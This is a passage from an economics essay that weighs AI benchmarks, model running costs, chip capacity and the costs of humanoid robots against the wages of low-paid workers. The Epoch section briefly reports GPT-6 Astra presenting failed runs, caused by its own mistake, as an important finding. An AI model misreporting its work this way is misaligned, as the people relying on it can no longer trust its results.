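GDPval, a test created by OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The occupations include lawyers and engineers, but also shipping clerks, rental clerks and concierges. Each task is to produce something people make at work, such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the grader is an expert in the field who sees the task and ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

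The professionals who created the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, so matching them is much harder than matching a below-average worker. In an update to the original results, the best model still won or tied about 74% of the comparisons. Someone in the weaker half of a profession would presumably win or tie less often against such experienced colleagues.

Newer models have come out since, but some of the newest rankings don't include people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses GDPval tasks to compare models only with one another, so it doesn't show how often they would beat a worker such as a shipping clerk. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of two other models with 1857 and 1856. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the top three are almost level.

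#### A test with weak and strong accountants

Test results seldom show how much human workers differ from one another. One exception is a small study by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help build and test AI systems, described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). Twelve licensed accountants, with about five and a half years of experience on average, worked through four sets of a company's month-end accounting tasks. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

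The accountants' scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. OpenAI's o3 had passed the human average in spring 2025, so AI took roughly a year and a half to go from an average accountant's score to a perfect one.

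The results don't show that a typical accountant gets most of her work wrong, because the tasks come from a test designed to make AI models fail. One overlooked number could ruin most of a person's score, and the task writers expected a junior accountant to score only about 30%. Participants also had no colleagues to ask and no experience with the company. Barton doesn't think the results show that accountants are replaceable, because the tasks mostly required paying attention to detail and following instructions closely, which AI is especially good at.

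The range of human scores still matters for the argument about unemployability. All 12 people had passed the same licensing exams, but some got nothing right, so an AI that only equaled the average would have beaten several of them at this kind of work.

### Whole projects

Most jobs involve longer pieces of work than these. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animated advertisements, floor plans, web apps and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's instructions, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

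Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The best system reached 2.5% when the index came out. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

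| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best system when the index came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The setup also improved between some of these tests, so better models don't account for all of the gains. In the newest round, each system had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs to use and a second AI to criticize its drafts. But these scores predate the models released in autumn 2026, which probably do better.

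An early analysis of the failures found that 46% involved poor-quality work and 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. Some projects had more than one problem. The newer systems make subtler mistakes. When a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, Fable 5 produced a far better 3D model than earlier systems, but the prongs still looked unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and untextured.

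It isn't clear that a below-average worker would score higher than 15.8%. Each project came from a freelancer who specialized in that kind of work. The data-entry clerk couldn't design the ring, animate the advertisement or draw the floor plan, and would probably score close to zero. Even a good animator would fail most of the architecture projects. So the index shows that AI can't yet replace most specialists at their own projects, but it doesn't show whether AI is more capable than an unspecialized worker across the same range of digital work.

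### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models tried 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, group the tasks into five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centers and planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

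Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, meaning their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's. This doesn't mean they could take over 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

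In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and again none met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

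The test is partly biased against AI. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, models could keep failing the test while taking over more of the staff's work.

Epoch's employees are above average at research. Most people would fail these tasks too, including many who have held office jobs for decades. The results are good evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but they don't show that a company would rather employ a clerk than use Fable 5.2.

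### Why systems can win at set tasks and fail at whole jobs

In a test like GDPval, somebody has already decided what needs doing, written clear instructions and collected the relevant files, which is often much of the work in a real job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to be more useful as scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index improve. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do digital jobs from start to finish.

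The tests also leave out work that is hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects in which freelancers deal directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. It also excludes physical work, whose automation depends on what robots can do and what they cost. These exclusions remove much of what low-paid workers do. Receptionists and care assistants, for example, spend most of the day with other people, and their work can't be sent to a reviewer as a file.

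Small errors add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). People make mistakes at least as often in many kinds of work, but they often notice that something looks wrong and go back.

AI systems are not yet good at this kind of checking. The Center for AI Safety and its partners built an AI reviewer for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human reviewers on older systems. But it passed 17.9% of the projects done by GPT-5.5, a newer system, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. If an employer needs a person to check everything, the time spent checking offsets some of the labor that AI saves.

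People also get better at a job by doing it. A clerk learns in her first few months which suppliers send bad invoices and which of her manager's requests can wait. Epoch AI tests this kind of learning by having models play a complicated board game repeatedly. As of July 2026, it had found little evidence that they learn from experience, according to *The Epoch Brief*. This affects whether AI could follow displaced workers into new jobs. A company can give a model written notes about earlier mistakes, but somebody has to write good notes, and the model has to use them well.

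Progress on ordinary computer work has been fast. OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists filling out online forms and updating customer records among the model's abilities, and both are close to a clerk's job. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Uneven ability

AI systems have proved famous theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Yet in November 2026 no leading model could produce a research report that Epoch would accept from an employee. We would expect a person who could prove those theorems to produce such a report easily.

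AI systems' abilities are also uneven within narrower fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it had the highest overall score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the model set a record in mathematics but scored below Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The later models GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the overall index, but their scores were 17 points apart when they were tested on Epoch's actual work. An employer who knew only their index scores would have expected them to be about equally useful.

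The business school professor Ethan Mollick calls this combination "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. He says the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. His definition is narrower than the one used here because it leaves out physical work and dealing with people. He points out that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

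#### Why a single level misleads

An employer can learn a lot about a person from a test score because human abilities tend to occur together. If an applicant reads at Level 4, the employer can safely assume that she will recognize a colleague's voice and remember yesterday's meeting. An AI with the same score may be unable to do a job that any Level 2 reader can do, so the employer has to test each ability separately.

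How long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too. But on the Remote Labor Index, systems did as well on projects that had taken freelancers longer, if anything slightly better. They took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

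An average can therefore hide the weakness that matters. Suppose an employer scores the clerk and an AI system from 0 to 10 on four parts of her job, and needs at least 5 on each:

| Part of the job | Clerk | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Typing up invoices | 6 | 10 |
| Reconciling accounts | 5 | 10 |
| Spotting duplicate bills | 6 | 9 |
| Settling a supplier's complaint over several weeks | 6 | 3 |
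| Average | 5.75 | 8 |

The system has a much higher average, but unlike the clerk, it can't do the job alone. She may still lose her job. If ten clerks each spend a fifth of their time on complaints, the employer could give all the other work to the system and keep two clerks to handle the complaints. The other eight would lose their jobs unless lower costs brought in enough new business to keep them busy.

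Those eight might still find other work, perhaps using a skill that no test has measured. The test results are another reason to doubt Amodei's idea that AI overtakes the least able people first. The order in which AI takes over tasks has little to do with how hard people find them, so a weak reader who is skilled at manual work may stay employable longer than a strong reader who can only do desk work.

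A more direct test would give machines and people from the bottom third of the workforce the same series of unfamiliar entry-level jobs, such as running a reception desk, keeping a stockroom in order and chasing unpaid bills. After a month in each job, employers would decide which people and machines to keep. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tasks are much easier to run, but they can't show whether AI could do every job that a below-average worker could learn.

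## What it costs to have a model do a worker's job

When an AI model can do a task, using it is usually much cheaper than paying a person. But employers also have to pay people to check the model's work and redo what it gets wrong, and these costs don't fall when models get cheaper. The price of the model itself, or its running cost, depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes.

### How running costs add up

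AI companies usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. The running cost of a task is therefore:

running cost = attempts × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

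Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million tokens it writes. Reading a 2,000-token customer complaint costs 0.6 cents, and writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning and reply costs 1.5 cents, for a total of about 2 cents. If only half of its replies are usable, the model needs two attempts on average, so a usable reply costs about 4 cents.

An agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, costs far more to run on longer tasks. At each step it rereads everything that has happened so far, as Quartz (2026) explains. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the agent reads 2.55 million tokens in total, which costs $7.65. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens it reads.

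Providers can store the results of earlier reading and charge less for repeated text, often about a tenth of the normal price. That would cut the $7.65 to about $1.04. The discount matters because rereading makes up most of what agents do. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Quartz also reports that Stanford researchers found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and questions about code.

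### How fast the price of the same performance falls

A token costs much less than it used to. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million and scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, according to data from Epoch AI. But token prices alone exaggerate the savings, because newer models often write more tokens per task. If tokens become ten times cheaper and a model uses five times as many, the task costs half as much.

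Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest token prices available at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price fell for models with the same score. They left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer choosing on price and score would have no reason to buy it.

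| Test | How many times cheaper each year | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software test is the closest to paid work, but they had prices for so few models on that test that the price may not have fallen at all.

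One study estimated how much of the fall in prices came from better algorithms by looking at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For the same performance on science and mathematics tests, prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Chips also became about 30% cheaper each year for the same computing power. Without that effect, prices fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which the study attributes to better algorithms. Prices of other models fell faster, probably in part because companies accepted smaller profit margins, and margins can't keep shrinking forever.

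In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found a faster decline. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, so a task costs about 8% of what it did a year earlier. They used five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates.

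Prices have fallen unevenly. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and that by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. That is about 725 times cheaper in under 18 months, whereas the average rate of decline would have made it only about 47 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, within the science test, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 a year for the lowest.

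The exact rate at which prices fall may not matter much to whether workers become permanently unemployable. Suppose a model can do everything in a clerk's job but costs $100 for each hour of the clerk's work. If that price fell by a factor of 13 each year, it would drop below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour in about a year. It would take about 20 months at a factor of 5 and about five years at a factor of 1.7, which are all short periods compared with a working life.

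However, the price can only start to fall once some model can do the job. Both studies measure the cost of answering questions or solving problems that are easy to grade, so neither shows that the cost of doing a clerk's whole job falls at the same rate. Bills don't necessarily fall either, because many customers switch to newer models and give them harder work.

### Why the newest models can cost more

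The price of a given test score is falling, but the price of the best available score has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold each year. The best models were often larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test.

AI could become able to do long tasks before it can do them affordably. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the task's length to get an hourly cost. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $30, its hourly cost is $15,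 however quickly the model finishes.

Ord estimated these costs in December 2025 from a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with more spending. Models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

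A critic who reanalyzed METR's data argued that Ord's method greatly overstates the costs. METR's chart shows the most a model was allowed to spend on each task, but most tasks cost far less. The limit has to be high enough to pay for some very long tasks, because success on those raises the measured horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks that take people one to two hours, the typical cost was only $1.29.

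In this reanalysis, recent models do tasks near their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that percentage hasn't risen as models have improved. Time horizons grew almost as fast when the critic counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay. The reanalysis is better evidence about typical costs than Ord's estimate because it uses the spending on individual tasks. But the 3% figure leaves out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

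The comparison also uses software engineers' pay. Three percent of $120 an hour is $3.60, about half the federal minimum wage. A model doesn't get cheaper when it replaces a lower-paid worker, so its price advantage is smaller over a clerk than over an engineer, unless the clerk's tasks need fewer tokens.

People can still be cheaper on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending beyond which hiring people gives better value than running an agent. METR tested six models on speeding up a program that people had already optimized heavily. Human experts needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model gave better value than people only for the first few thousand dollars of spending.

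If Ord is right about the newest models, high prices would probably delay automation rather than prevent it. At the rate Emberson and Roodman found, a task that costs $120 an hour today would cost about $9 an hour in a year. A delay of a year or two matters for whether mass unemployability comes before superintelligence, but makes little difference to whether machines eventually undercut the wage floor.

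### The full cost of one task

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and a task takes her an hour. Her employer could have a model do it for $2 instead. Someone paid $20 an hour then spends ten minutes checking the result, which costs $3.33. One time in five the result is unusable and a person redoes the task, which adds an average of $4 per task. The total is $9.33, less than half the $20 the worker would be paid.

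| Price of a model run | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $3.33 | $4 | $22.33 | Person |
| $2 | $3.33 | $4 | $9.33 | Model |
| Free | $3.33 | $4 | $7.33 | Model |

The model is worth using if a run costs less than $12.67. Below that price, further cuts help less and less, because the employer would still pay $7.33 for human work even if the model were free. Once a run costs $2, halving the failure rate saves as much as making the model free.

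Even a free model may not be worth using if it fails too often. Claude Fable 5 failed about 84% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. At that failure rate, checking the model's work and redoing the failed tasks in this example would cost $20.17 per task, slightly more than having the worker do everything. In practice, a person could often save time by fixing the model's draft instead of starting again.

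Running the model again is another way to deal with failures. If the second attempt also has an 80% chance of success, and a person takes over only after two failures, the average cost falls from $9.33 to $7.20. But the second attempt may well fail for the same reason as the first, so the real saving is probably smaller.

The example also assumes that the checker catches every mistake. Suppose she misses a quarter of them, and each missed mistake costs $100 to fix later. The average cost then rises to $13.33. An employer whose mistakes are expensive, such as a pharmacy, may therefore keep a person on a task long after a model has become cheap.

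#### Whether a worker could keep the task by accepting less pay

If the people who check and redo the model's work still earn $20 an hour, the worker could keep the task by accepting less than $9.33 an hour. This wage ceiling for the task is above the federal minimum wage.

But lower wages also make checking and redoing the model's work cheaper. Each task given to the model takes an average of 22 minutes of human work, 10 for checking and 12 for redoing. If everyone earns the same hourly wage, w, the model costs $2 + 0.367w per task and the worker costs w. The worker is cheaper only if w is below about $3.16, which is less than half the federal minimum wage. In a country where office workers earn $2 an hour, the same model at the same price would not be worth using.

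If running the model is free, having her do the task without it costs more at any wage, because using the model always takes less human time. The employer still needs people for the other 22 minutes, so this doesn't make her unemployable. A firm with 100 workers would need about 37 to complete the same number of tasks, but it could keep all 100 if lower costs brought in 2.7 times as much work.

Below-average workers may have trouble getting the jobs that remain. The checker has to recognize wrong answers that look plausible, and the person redoing failures gets the cases that were too hard for the model. An employer that needs only 37 people would probably keep those who are best at these tasks and let the others go.

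### How many agents the world's chips could run

Even cheap AI can't replace many people if there isn't enough computing power to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using the most capable models.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch estimated the number of AI agents that could run at once. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and its supply limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of chips, in units of Nvidia's GB300. It then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once.

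An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. The estimated number of agents could therefore work as many hours as about 140–700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

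These figures describe what the chips could do if all of them ran agents all the time. Companies also use chips to train new models and run experiments, and delays in building data centers could keep some chips idle. When Li and Bye estimate possible revenue, they assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. With the same share, agents running on the most capable models would be equivalent to about 28–140 million full-time workers.

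Hours of work are also a poor measure of how many people AI could replace, because an agent may do a person's day of work in an hour or spend that hour producing something unusable. But even the lower estimates are large compared with one country's desk workforce, so a shortage of chips seems unlikely to protect most desk workers for decades.

The world's capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The same chips can run more agents as hardware and software improve, so counting chips alone understates the growth.

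### Who gets scarce computing

When computing is scarce, it goes to the customers who will pay the most for it. Suppose agents can do three kinds of work, and employers would pay these amounts for an hour of an agent's time:

| Work | Most an employer would pay per hour | Agents employers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | $60 | 6 million |
| Accounting | $35 | 5 million |
| Data entry | $15 | 20 million |

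If the world can run only 10 million agents, programming takes 6 million of them and accounting the other 4 million. An agent then costs $35 an hour, so nobody uses one for data entry, and data-entry clerks keep their jobs even though agents could do the work. With 12 million agents, a million are left for data entry and the price falls to $15. With more than 31 million, there are more agents than uses for them, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the chips, which also lowers the most that clerks can earn.

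Scarce computing can protect low-paid desk workers for a time, by the same mechanism that keeps wages up in Restrepo's model. AI would then displace some well-paid people first, the opposite of the order Amodei expects. But displaced programmers and accountants might apply for the clerks' jobs, which would push down pay or leave the weakest applicants without work.

Low-paid work may also need much less computing. Suppose an hour of programming is worth $60 and takes 30 units of computing, while an hour of data entry is worth $15 and takes one unit. Programming then earns $2 per unit and data entry earns $15, so a company selling computing would serve the data-entry firm first. A shortage of computing therefore protects only workers whose work is worth little per unit of computing. It probably wouldn't protect someone who types invoices, but it might protect someone who handles a supplier's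 complaint over several weeks, because an AI agent would have to keep rereading a long record.

Employers can also turn to smaller models when the best ones become expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users moved to cheaper ones. It also predicts that efficiency will improve fast enough for future small models to match today's best. High prices might therefore protect a clerk whose work requires one of today's best models only until a small model can do the same work.

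The shortage could also turn into a surplus. Li and Bye estimate that the leading AI companies' revenue will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Selling 20% of the projected computing at current prices would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Unless demand grows much faster than it has so far, companies would have to cut prices or leave chips idle. Lower prices would make agents worthwhile for lower-paid work.

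## What it costs to have a robot do a worker's job

A clerk who loses her desk job to software can still pack boxes, unless a robot packs them for less than she needs to live on. The cost of a robot's work has to be calculated separately from the cost of software, because every robot must be built, installed and repaired. A robot costs its owner almost as much when idle as when working, so its cost per hour of work depends heavily on its utilization, the number of hours it works in a year.

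Speed and supervision matter too. A robot that works half as fast as a person costs twice as much for the same output, and one that often gets stuck needs a person nearby to free it. Putting these together:

cost of a person's hour of work = (lifetime cost ÷ hours worked + supervision per hour) ÷ speed compared with a person

A robot's lifetime cost includes the machine, its installation and its upkeep. Suppose that cost is $100,000, and the robot works 10,000 hours and needs $2 of supervision an hour. Each hour of its work then costs $12. If it works at 80% of a person's speed, the employer pays $15 for the work a person does in an hour.

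### What a Digit costs

The most detailed public prices come from Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes Digit, a two-legged humanoid robot that carries plastic bins around warehouses and factories. Before it went public in November 2026, Agility had to publish its finances and its plans for the newest version, Digit 5.

A customer can buy Agility Robotics' Digit 5 robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That comes to about $400,000 over the five years Agility expects the robot to last. Leasing one costs $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment.

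These are the company's projections, and actual contracts may differ. One actual sale was in 2025, when Agility sold five robots to one of its own investors for $210,000 each, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture capitalist's analysis of the filing.

Agility assumes that a Digit will work about 120 hours a week, or 31,000 hours in five years. A bought Digit costs about $13 an hour on that schedule and $40 an hour on a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. Rojas (2026) calculates in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that a leased Digit costs about $17 an hour on two 10-hour shifts, six days a week, and about $51 an hour on one 40-hour shift.

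The company compares these costs with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. But the comparison assumes that a Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person. The bank JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, according to Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, an investor's commentary. Halving the output doubles the cost:

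| | Cost on two long shifts | Cost on one shift | Hours a week needed to beat $30.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, same output as a person | $13 | $40 | 51 |
| Leased, same output as a person | $17 | $51 | 68 |
| Bought, half a person's output | $26 | $80 | 101 |
| Leased, half a person's output | $34 | $103 | 135 |

At half a person's output, a leased Digit would never beat the worker on the schedule Agility plans.

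Even 120 hours a week may be hard to reach. According to The Robot Report, an earlier Digit needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work, which would have limited it to 112 hours a week even with no other stops. Agility designed Digit 5 to work 20 hours a day. But it can work that long only if the customer has enough for it to do, and Sankar points out that a warehouse may run only one shift in a slow month such as February.

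Agility tells investors that a customer would recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that this figure divides the $200,000 price by about $190,000 of labor saved each year, and leaves out deployment and upkeep. With those costs included, payback takes about 1.4 years on the full schedule. On one shift it would take almost nine years, longer than the robot is supposed to last. Agility also assumes that the worker's cost will rise by 5% a year, which accounts for nearly a fifth of the savings it projects.

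Two other assumptions favor the robot. One is that it lasts five years. Agility wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, and Sankar suspects that this included older robots that didn't last that long. If a bought Digit lasted only three years, its cost on two long shifts would rise from $13 to about $18 an hour. The other assumption is that a worker costs $30.50 an hour, which may be more than most do. The median American who moves goods by hand earns $18.38 an hour, and Sankar puts the full cost of employing one at $24–28. A leased Digit would have to work about 80 hours a week to be cheaper than a worker who costs $26 an hour.

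### Beating the wage floor

Like cheap software, a robot that costs less than a worker's current pay may only lower her wage ceiling. If a leased Digit costs $17 an hour and works as fast as she does, her employer could still match that cost by paying her about $15.80 an hour plus its share of payroll taxes, with no benefits. That wage is 14% less than the median. She becomes unemployable only if machines can do every job she could get for less than her wage floor.

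At Agility's prices, a Digit robot that does as much work per hour as a person can't be cheaper than a worker at a wage floor of $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage. A bought Digit costs $80,000 a year, so it would have to work more than 11,000 hours a year to match that wage, and a year has only 8,760 hours. If the floor were $3, as it might be in a country with low living costs, the Digit would need almost 27,000 hours. A leased Digit would need even more.

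Over 31,000 hours, a worker paid $7.25 an hour costs about $225,000. Deployment and upkeep for a Digit would cost $200,000 over the same hours, so the robot itself would have to cost less than $25,000 to be cheaper than the worker. At $3 an hour, the worker costs $93,000, and a Digit would be more expensive even if Agility gave the machine away and charged only for deployment and upkeep. If a Digit produced half as much as a person, even a free one would cost more than the $7.25 worker for the same output.

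Several US states have minimum wages above $15 an hour. Where the minimum is $16, a purchased Digit robot that matched a person's output would cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker if it worked about 97 hours a week, and the worker couldn't legally keep the task by accepting lower pay. So the same robot could shut her out of warehouse work in one state and only lower her pay in another.

Robots will probably get cheaper. Sankar reports that the parts for a Digit 5 cost Agility about $150,000, and that the company hopes to reduce this to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000. It also expects to spend $15,000 installing each robot and $15,000 a year servicing it. If competition pushed the price down to these costs, with no profit for Agility, an hour of a person's work would cost:

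| Cost of parts | Two long shifts, same output | Two long shifts, half the output | One shift, same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $7.74 | $15.48 | $24.00 |
| $75,000 | $5.32 | $10.65 | $16.50 |
| $30,000 | $3.87 | $7.74 | $12.00 |

A Digit could cost less than the federal minimum wage if Agility met its first cost target, passed on all the savings, and sold the robot to a customer who could keep it busy for two long shifts at a person's speed. If any of these conditions weren't met, the worker might still be cheaper. None of the costs in the table is below $3, and installation and servicing alone come to $2.90 an hour on the full schedule. In countries with very low minimum wages, cheaper servicing or faster work would therefore matter more than a cheaper machine.

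Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) points out that for a task that is the same every time, a specialized machine is almost always cheaper than a humanoid. A box packer could therefore lose her job to a packing machine long before a humanoid like Digit could do it for less than she does. But if she then moved to a hotel laundry, the packing machine couldn't do her new job. General-purpose robots matter more for unemployability because one design might eventually compete with her for many different jobs.

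### Why estimates run from $2 to more than $35 an hour

Published estimates of what a humanoid costs per hour range from $2 to more than $35, mostly because they count different things.

The $2 figure comes from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger. It is the projected operating cost of advanced robots that would sell for $20,000–30,000 in 2035. According to Minevich, it covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but not the purchase of the robot. The purchase price of a $25,000 robot would add about 80 cents an hour if it worked 31,000 hours, or $2.50 if it worked 10,000. The projection depends more on upkeep becoming very cheap. Software and maintenance for a purchased Digit cost almost $6 an hour on Agility's schedule and $18 on one shift.

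JPMorgan estimates that robot labor costs $10–12 an hour. Minevich estimates about $12 for a $90,000 industrial robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years, with $9 going to the hardware and the rest to upkeep. If the robot worked only 1,000 hours a year over the same period, the hardware alone would cost $18 an hour. Neither estimate accounts for robots working more slowly than people. JPMorgan also estimates that it takes two robots to replace one worker, so if its hourly figure is for one robot's time, replacing a worker would cost $20–24 an hour.

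The figures above $35 come from reports on early factory deployments. Minevich explains that such estimates often reflect robots that work few hours while people watch them closely. They are a poor guide to what the same robots would cost once customers learned to keep them busy.

RethinkX, a group that forecasts rapid technological disruption, starts its forecast with a robot that costs $200,000 over its life and works 20,000 hours, or $10 an hour. It predicts that the cost will fall below $1 an hour before 2035. At that rate, 31,000 hours of work from Agility's Digit robot would cost less than $31,000 in total, less than Agility charges for one year of software and maintenance.

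Assumptions about a robot's output make just as much difference. Morgan Stanley estimated that one humanoid costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people earning $25 an hour, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. JPMorgan assumes it takes two robots to do the work of one person. If a company buys a Digit and runs it for two long shifts, replacing an hour of a person's work costs $26 under JPMorgan's ratio and about $6.50 under Morgan Stanley's, which is below the federal minimum wage. Agility hasn't published how many bins a Digit moves in an hour, as Rojas notes, so outsiders can't check which ratio is more accurate.

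### What robots do at customer sites

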